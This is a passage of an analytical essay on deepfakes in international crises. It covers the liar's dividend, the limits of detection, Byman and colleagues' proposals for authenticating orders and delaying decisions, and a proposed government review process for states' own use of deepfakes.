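Byman is more hopeful about the long run. He told Lostri that better technology might expose today's deepfakes in one or two years, even if nobody can identify them now. In their Lawfare article of May 2024, Byman and colleagues wrote that detection was in its infancy but "improving by leaps and bounds". Both this view and the 2023 report's prediction that detection would eventually fail can be right, because an old fake stays the same while detectors improve, and a historian has far more time to examine it than a president does.

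Late exposure mainly matters to a government that cares about its reputation, and Byman uses it as a reason for democracies not to make deepfakes. It would do little to stop an aggressor who needs people to believe the fake for only a few days. Naujocks's account of the Gleiwitz raid, for example, came after the war.

### When people doubt what is real

Detectors can also add to what Chesney and Citron called the liar's dividend. Each of the 9,900 genuine videos flagged as fake in the illustration lets somebody claim that software has proved the evidence false.

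A photograph from the Iran war shows how this can happen. After the American strike on the school in Minab, Iran's foreign minister posted a picture of rows of small, freshly dug graves. *Generative AI and Atrocity Denial in War* (Alimardani and Rigot, 2026) reports that some Iranian opposition accounts abroad said AI had made it. Later checks confirmed it was real. The suspicion wasn't absurd, since Full Fact, a British fact-checking organisation, found that people were sharing a separate, AI-generated image of the burial as real.

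It is hard to say who lied, because the people who called the photograph fake may have believed what they said, and they had good reasons to distrust the Iranian government. The doubt still helped anyone who wanted to play down the strike. Alimardani and Rigot argue that a false claim needs only to create "an interval of doubt", because the first impression remains after the correction. They give no evidence that the dispute over the graves changed a military or diplomatic decision.

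Some forgers create such doubt deliberately. In April 2024 somebody used AI to add a third leg to an injured man in a genuine photograph from Gaza's Al Shifa hospital, and people circulated the picture as proof that images of Palestinian victims were fake. A government could use the same trick in a crisis by publishing a poor imitation of the evidence against it and then exposing the imitation.

Byman and his coauthors extend the idea to armies in the Brookings report, where they call ignoring a genuine order the mirror image of obeying a false one. Unlike the liar's dividend, this doesn't require anyone to lie, since a warning about deepfakes from the soldiers' own side could be enough to cause it. In a crisis, soldiers might ignore an order to hold fire or pull back, and the other side would then see troops advancing after their government had promised to stop them. Byman and his coauthors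 don't explicitly describe that danger, and they give no example of an army disobeying a real order for this reason.

The closest evidence is about civilians rather than leaders. Alimardani and Rigot report that during the attacks on Iran in June 2025, many Iranians doubted Israeli warnings of strikes on their neighbourhoods. AI-generated alerts were circulating alongside the official ones. But Iranians had other reasons to doubt the warnings, including decades of lies from their own government, a communications blackout and warnings that described the areas vaguely or wrongly. AI probably made the confusion worse, though it's impossible to say by how much.

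Gabon is the Brookings report's closest example of doubt about a recording leading to violence. President Ali Bongo had been abroad for medical treatment since October 2018 when the disputed video address appeared at New Year. On January 7, 2019, soldiers seized the state radio station and attempted a coup, which failed within hours. They said on air that the address had strengthened doubts about his ability to govern.

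That statement fits a genuine video of a sick man at least as well as it fits a fake. The suspicion of a deepfake mattered a great deal to the coup if the soldiers thought the government had faked the video, but it had little to do with the coup if they thought they were watching Bongo himself. The case is too uncertain to support much of the argument.

The best test of the liar's dividend comes from domestic politics. In *The Liar's Dividend*, Kaylyn Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno (2024) ran five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants learned about real scandals involving politicians and then saw invented responses to them. In some responses, the politician falsely claimed that the story was fake, either to make people unsure of the facts or to rally supporters against opponents. These claims raised support for the politician and worked better than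 apologising or saying nothing when participants had read about the scandal, but they were largely ineffective when participants had seen it on video.

That is awkward for Byman and his coauthors, who worry most about doubt over realistic audio and video. The finding may be out of date, because the experiments took place before the generators in the 2026 tests existed, and people who have seen many convincing fakes may be readier to doubt a video. The participants were also ordinary citizens judging politicians at home, with no intelligence reports to compare with the story, no deadline, and nothing to lose by being wrong. A commander who doubts a genuine order loses time even if he obeys it in the end, and a survey about support for politicians can't measure that delay.

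## What do they want governments to do, and would it make a crisis safer?

Byman and his coauthors expect deepfakes to become harder to spot, so several of their proposals are ways to prove that a message is genuine. A commander who can check an order against a code, for example, doesn't have to judge whether the face or voice giving it is real. They also want leaders to wait before acting on a doubtful recording, and democracies to review any plan to make deepfakes of their own.

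### Protecting orders, evidence and public opinion

In their 2023 Brookings report, Byman and colleagues suggest authenticating orders during operations with a separate source of information, such as a verification code, to prove who sent them. A forger who copied a general's voice perfectly would still need the code. The same check would reassure soldiers who doubted a genuine order. The essay in The Wall Street Journal adds that armed forces must make sure a deepfake can't trigger an automated system.

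Byman and his coauthors' most useful proposal for a crisis is probably to verify military orders with passwords and codes, which armies have used for centuries. The main weakness is that people skip the check. Pakistan's presidential staff had a procedure for verifying calls in 2008 but didn't follow it on the night of the hoax. A code also protects only people who agreed on one beforehand. Two hostile governments could arrange one for calls between their leaders, but Byman and his coauthors discuss codes only for military orders.

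The Brookings report recommends systems that show where a file came from and who has handled it since. An intelligence agency with such records would be harder to fool with a planted recording of an enemy's invasion plan. A government could also use them to defend genuine evidence against a claim that it is fake. But much wartime footage comes from bystanders' phones and loses the record of its origin as people copy it. Even a complete record wouldn't expose a false flag, because footage of a staged attack can be genuine, as it would have been if the SS had filmed its men in Polish uniforms at Gleiwitz.

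Warning soldiers and the public before a fake appears, which Byman and his coauthors call "pre-bunking", protects them from believing it. Their model is Ukraine's warning about a fake surrender video. Ukraine had the advantage of guessing correctly what the fake would show. A vaguer warning to distrust all video could make soldiers more likely to ignore real orders.

Byman and his coauthors also want analysts and journalists to be more open about how sure they are. Analysts should be especially suspicious of anything from a single source, and journalists could borrow the confidence levels that intelligence agencies attach to their judgments. The Wall Street Journal essay suggests bright labels for unverified news. These measures might slow the acceptance of early, unchecked reports as fact, though a president who already expects an attack may act on a low-confidence judgment anyway.

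The Foreign Policy article of March 2026 calls on the American and Israeli governments to debunk deepfakes in near real time. Byman doubts they can do this alone, because social media companies own the networks on which deepfakes spread and private firms often have better engineers. Intelligence agencies may learn about a planned fake before it appears, and Byman wants them to share what they know and assign more people to the work. Faster debunking would mainly ease the pressure that voters and allies put on a leader. It would do little to stop an accuser who already wants a quarrel, as Qatar found in 2017.

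However, the US government has been cooperating less with the companies. Critics of this cooperation object to "jawboning", meaning government pressure on companies that has no formal legal authority behind it and may discourage free speech. In Defense One's *AI-enabled deception threatens future operations, raises chances of large conflict* (2026), a former State Department intelligence official says that the structures protecting Americans from foreign influence, such as the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force, "don't exist anymore". This is the account of one anonymous critic of the Trump administration, but if it is right, a company that discovers a foreign deepfake has fewer federal officials to report it to.

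### When waiting is safer

The Wall Street Journal essay says political leaders in a crisis "will have to build in delays" to check their information. It doesn't say how long they should wait, or what they should do if waiting is dangerous.

Suppose a leader sees a recording of an enemy preparing to attack, and can either act at once or wait for experts to establish whether it is real. Waiting is better when the chance that the recording is fake, multiplied by the harm of acting on a fake, is greater than the chance that it is real, multiplied by the harm of delay.

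In an invented example, a leader must decide whether to act on a recording at once or wait. If the recording has a 30 percent chance of being fake and acting on a fake would do 100 units of harm, the expected harm from acting at once is 30. If delaying action on a real recording would do 20 units of harm, the expected harm from waiting is 70 percent of 20, or 14, so the leader should wait. If the delay would do 50 units of harm, the expected harm from waiting rises to 35, and the leader should act. The two choices are equally good when the delay would do about 43 units of harm.

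This assumes that checking always gives the right answer. If experts caught only half of the fakes, a leader who waited would still act on the other half, which would add 15 to the expected loss. Even with the less harmful delay, the total would then be 29, barely less than the expected loss from acting at once.

In an unstable crisis, delay is dangerous because the enemy may attack during the hour that experts spend checking a recording. The advice to wait is therefore least useful in unstable crises, which are also when a fake is most dangerous. A government can reduce the risk of waiting in advance, for example by dispersing its aircraft or building shelters for them, so that it could still fight after a surprise attack. Byman and his coauthors don't discuss such measures, but their advice depends on them.

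If each government expects its rival to check the evidence before striking, each has less reason to fear a sudden attack, and waiting becomes safer for both. But a government planning an attack could release a few fakes first, so that its target hesitates over the genuine evidence. Leaders can also take steps short of an attack while they wait. Pakistan's alert in 2008 left time to expose the hoax, but it also put armed jets in the air.

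### Should a democracy fake a video to stop a war?

Byman, Linna and Subrahmanian presented the five scenarios from their 2024 CSIS report to six people: a retired US general, a retired general from Asia, a retired head of a US intelligence agency, a senior technology executive, a former senior lawyer at the White House and National Security Council, and a disinformation and technology specialist at a European think tank.

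In the invasion scenario, Country R is mobilizing its forces to invade a small neighbour. Western intelligence learns that R is preparing deepfakes that show the neighbour's troops firing first and its leaders planning to oppress an ethnic group. A democratic government considers releasing its own fake video, in which R's leader boasts that he makes fake videos and easily fools his people. It hopes to discredit R's deepfakes before they appear and make the leader less popular.

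The other scenarios also involve a temptation to lie for a good reason. In three of them, a government considers using deepfakes to bring down a hostile leader after a stolen election, to help an intelligence chief overthrow a ruler who is planning a genocide, or to calm a stock market after hackers fake bad news from a billionaire. In the fifth, a drug company plants fake designs for thieves to steal.

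The CSIS report proposes seven questions for a government planning to use a deepfake: whether it will work, who will see it, whom it could harm, whether it is legal, whom it portrays, what its goal is, and whether anyone could trace it to the government.

The fake in the invasion scenario does badly on most of these questions. R's leader could deny saying any of it, and the video would probably reach the democracy's own citizens. It portrays a national leader, and one retired American officer thought such fakes should require the president's approval. People would probably learn that the video was fake, since detectors improve and officials leak. In 2022 researchers exposed fake Twitter and Facebook accounts run by US Central Command, as The Intercept's *Pentagon Document* (2025) reports. The accounts had attracted little attention, but their exposure embarrassed the Pentagon. If the fake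 in the scenario were also exposed, R could dismiss genuine evidence of its plans as another Western forgery.

International law is a smaller obstacle. Byman and his coauthors think the video would probably count as propaganda, though it might be unlawful if the government intended it to coerce R. But the government already knows that R's deepfakes are coming, and it would be simpler to say so publicly, as Ukraine did in 2022.

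The fake could also bring the invasion forward. The CSIS report warns that fear, paranoia or perceived self-defense might lead a targeted leader to lash out at his own people, a neighbour or the country that made the video. In their May 2024 Lawfare article, Byman and colleagues add that an adversary might speed up an invasion or purge officers it suspects.

A fake can have such effects even if very few people see it. One example in the CSIS report is a recording, leaked only to Putin, in which his foreign intelligence chief and his top general seem to discuss treason. In the podcast by Lostri and colleagues, Byman points out that Putin too would want to keep such a recording quiet, which would limit the damage to public trust. But the fake might not make the crisis safer. A ruler who suspects his generals might keep the army at home, or he might replace cautious commanders with loyal ones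 and attack anyway.

The interviewees largely agreed that a government could use deepfakes to meet an immediate threat, to respond to another government's deepfakes, or to teach people how convincing fakes can be. Byman and his coauthors want deepfakes used for teaching to be clearly labeled.

Retaliation is the use most likely to worsen a crisis. The technology executive favored a policy of no first use, but thought that a victim should "flood the internet" with deepfakes in reply. The CSIS report acknowledges that somebody would have to decide how many fakes would deter an enemy without escalating the conflict, but doesn't suggest a number. The 2023 Brookings report advised democracies not to answer deepfake propaganda in kind. By May 2024, the coauthors were giving a much less risky example of tit for tat, a clearly labelled deepfake that shows people how easy such videos are to make.

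A government might face retaliation for a fake it didn't make. One American officer imagined a Silicon Valley company releasing a deepfake of Xi Jinping and China blaming the United States for it.

Six interviews about what experienced people think is acceptable can't measure what a leader would do after seeing a fake. The agreement was also weaker than it sounds. The CSIS report quotes only one or two people in favor of each accepted use, and Subrahmanian told Lostri that one of the six more or less opposed deepfakes under any circumstances.

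John Tramazzo, an Army lawyer who teaches at the Naval War College, proposes a simpler rule in a 2023 article for West Point's Modern War Institute. He wants the United States to develop deepfakes for deceiving enemies in armed conflict, but to avoid them short of war because they would damage US credibility. The law of war already permits a good deal of deception, such as a bogus order in the enemy's name, but it prohibits a fake invitation to meet the Red Cross that leads soldiers into an ambush. Tramazzo's rule would forbid the fake in the invasion scenario unless the democracy was already fighting R. It would be easier to apply in a hurry than seven questions, although governments may disagree about when a crisis has become an armed conflict.

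### A committee for deepfakes

Byman and his coauthors propose a review called the Deepfakes Equities Process, modelled on the American government's Vulnerabilities Equities Process. Under that existing process, when an agency finds a software flaw that its maker doesn't know about, a committee decides whether to report it so the company can fix it, or keep it secret for use against an adversary. Secrecy may help American spies, but it leaves Americans who use the same software exposed.

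The comparison is useful because it treats an operation abroad as a risk to people at home. But a software flaw exists whatever the committee decides, so doing nothing about it is also dangerous. The committee could usually reject a proposed deepfake without putting its own citizens at risk, because a deepfake does no harm until somebody makes it.

In Byman, Linna and Subrahmanian's version for CSIS, a senior director of the National Security Council would chair the committee. The Pentagon, the State Department, the Treasury, the Justice Department and the office that oversees the country's intelligence agencies would each send a representative. The president would have to approve any deepfake the committee recommended, though the secretary of defense might take over that role during a war.

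The committee might also include someone from outside government who has a security clearance and would represent the public. If an agency wanted to make a deepfake of a minority being repressed abroad, this person might point out that members of the same minority in the United States would fear for their relatives. Byman told Lostri that deciding who should represent the American people was one of the hardest parts of the design, and that he wanted to study it further.

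None of the seven questions is directly about whether the target might respond with force. That possibility comes up in the discussion of harms, but a committee concerned mainly with public trust could overlook it. A separate question about the target's likely military response would make the process more useful in a crisis.

Lostri asked whether a committee would be too slow for the emergencies that make deepfakes tempting. Byman conceded that the first decisions might take weeks or months, but he expected later ones to go faster because officials could compare them with earlier cases. He pointed to the targeted killing of terrorist leaders, which at first got the highest-level attention and later became a fairly efficient routine.

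That reply is only partly reassuring. Officials had many similar strikes to compare, but a deepfake of a foreign leader on the eve of a war ought to be rare. Routine approval could also weaken the caution that the committee is meant to provide. In most crises a slow committee would be an advantage, because a state that delays its own deepfake usually just misses an opportunity, while one that delays a military strike could lose its air force. The obvious exception is a coming genocide.

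Slow approval does more harm when a government wants to publish the truth. In Small Wars Journal's *What Strategy Demands from Influence Practitioners* (2026), Colonel John Wilcox of the US Army imagines an operator who has waited more than 72 hours for permission to release a truthful exposé of foreign influence. Meanwhile, a deepfake of an allied commander committing a war crime has reached three million views. Wilcox wants the military to set limits in advance and let its staff act freely within them. That would suit the fast debunking Byman wants, but it would be a poor rule for making deepfakes, at least until governments have much more experience with them.

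In the Brookings report, Byman and his coauthors also propose an international agreement or code of conduct, perhaps under the United Nations, because a national committee can't restrain other countries. They cite the Budapest Convention of 2001, which helps countries exchange information in cybercrime investigations, as an imperfect precedent. They expect little enthusiasm from states that already use deepfakes, but think even these states might accept limits on fakes that could disrupt industry or health care. Such limits wouldn't protect a president from a hoax call during a crisis. A code would also be harder to enforce than a treaty against criminals, because the governments that signed it would themselves have a reason to cheat.

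There seems to be no public record of any government adopting such a process or code by late 2026, though a classified review might not leave one. Britain has concentrated on detection. The UK government's *Government leads global fight against deepfake threats* describes a plan to work with Microsoft and others on common standards for testing detectors against threats such as fraud and impersonation.

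US Special Operations Command still had offensive deepfakes on its list of wanted technology in 2025, two years after The Intercept first reported its interest. A spokesman said that Pentagon rules require human oversight and decision-making for all AI capabilities. A single officer in the same command could meet that requirement, whereas Byman and his coauthors want diplomats, lawyers and someone from outside government to review any plan to use a deepfake too.
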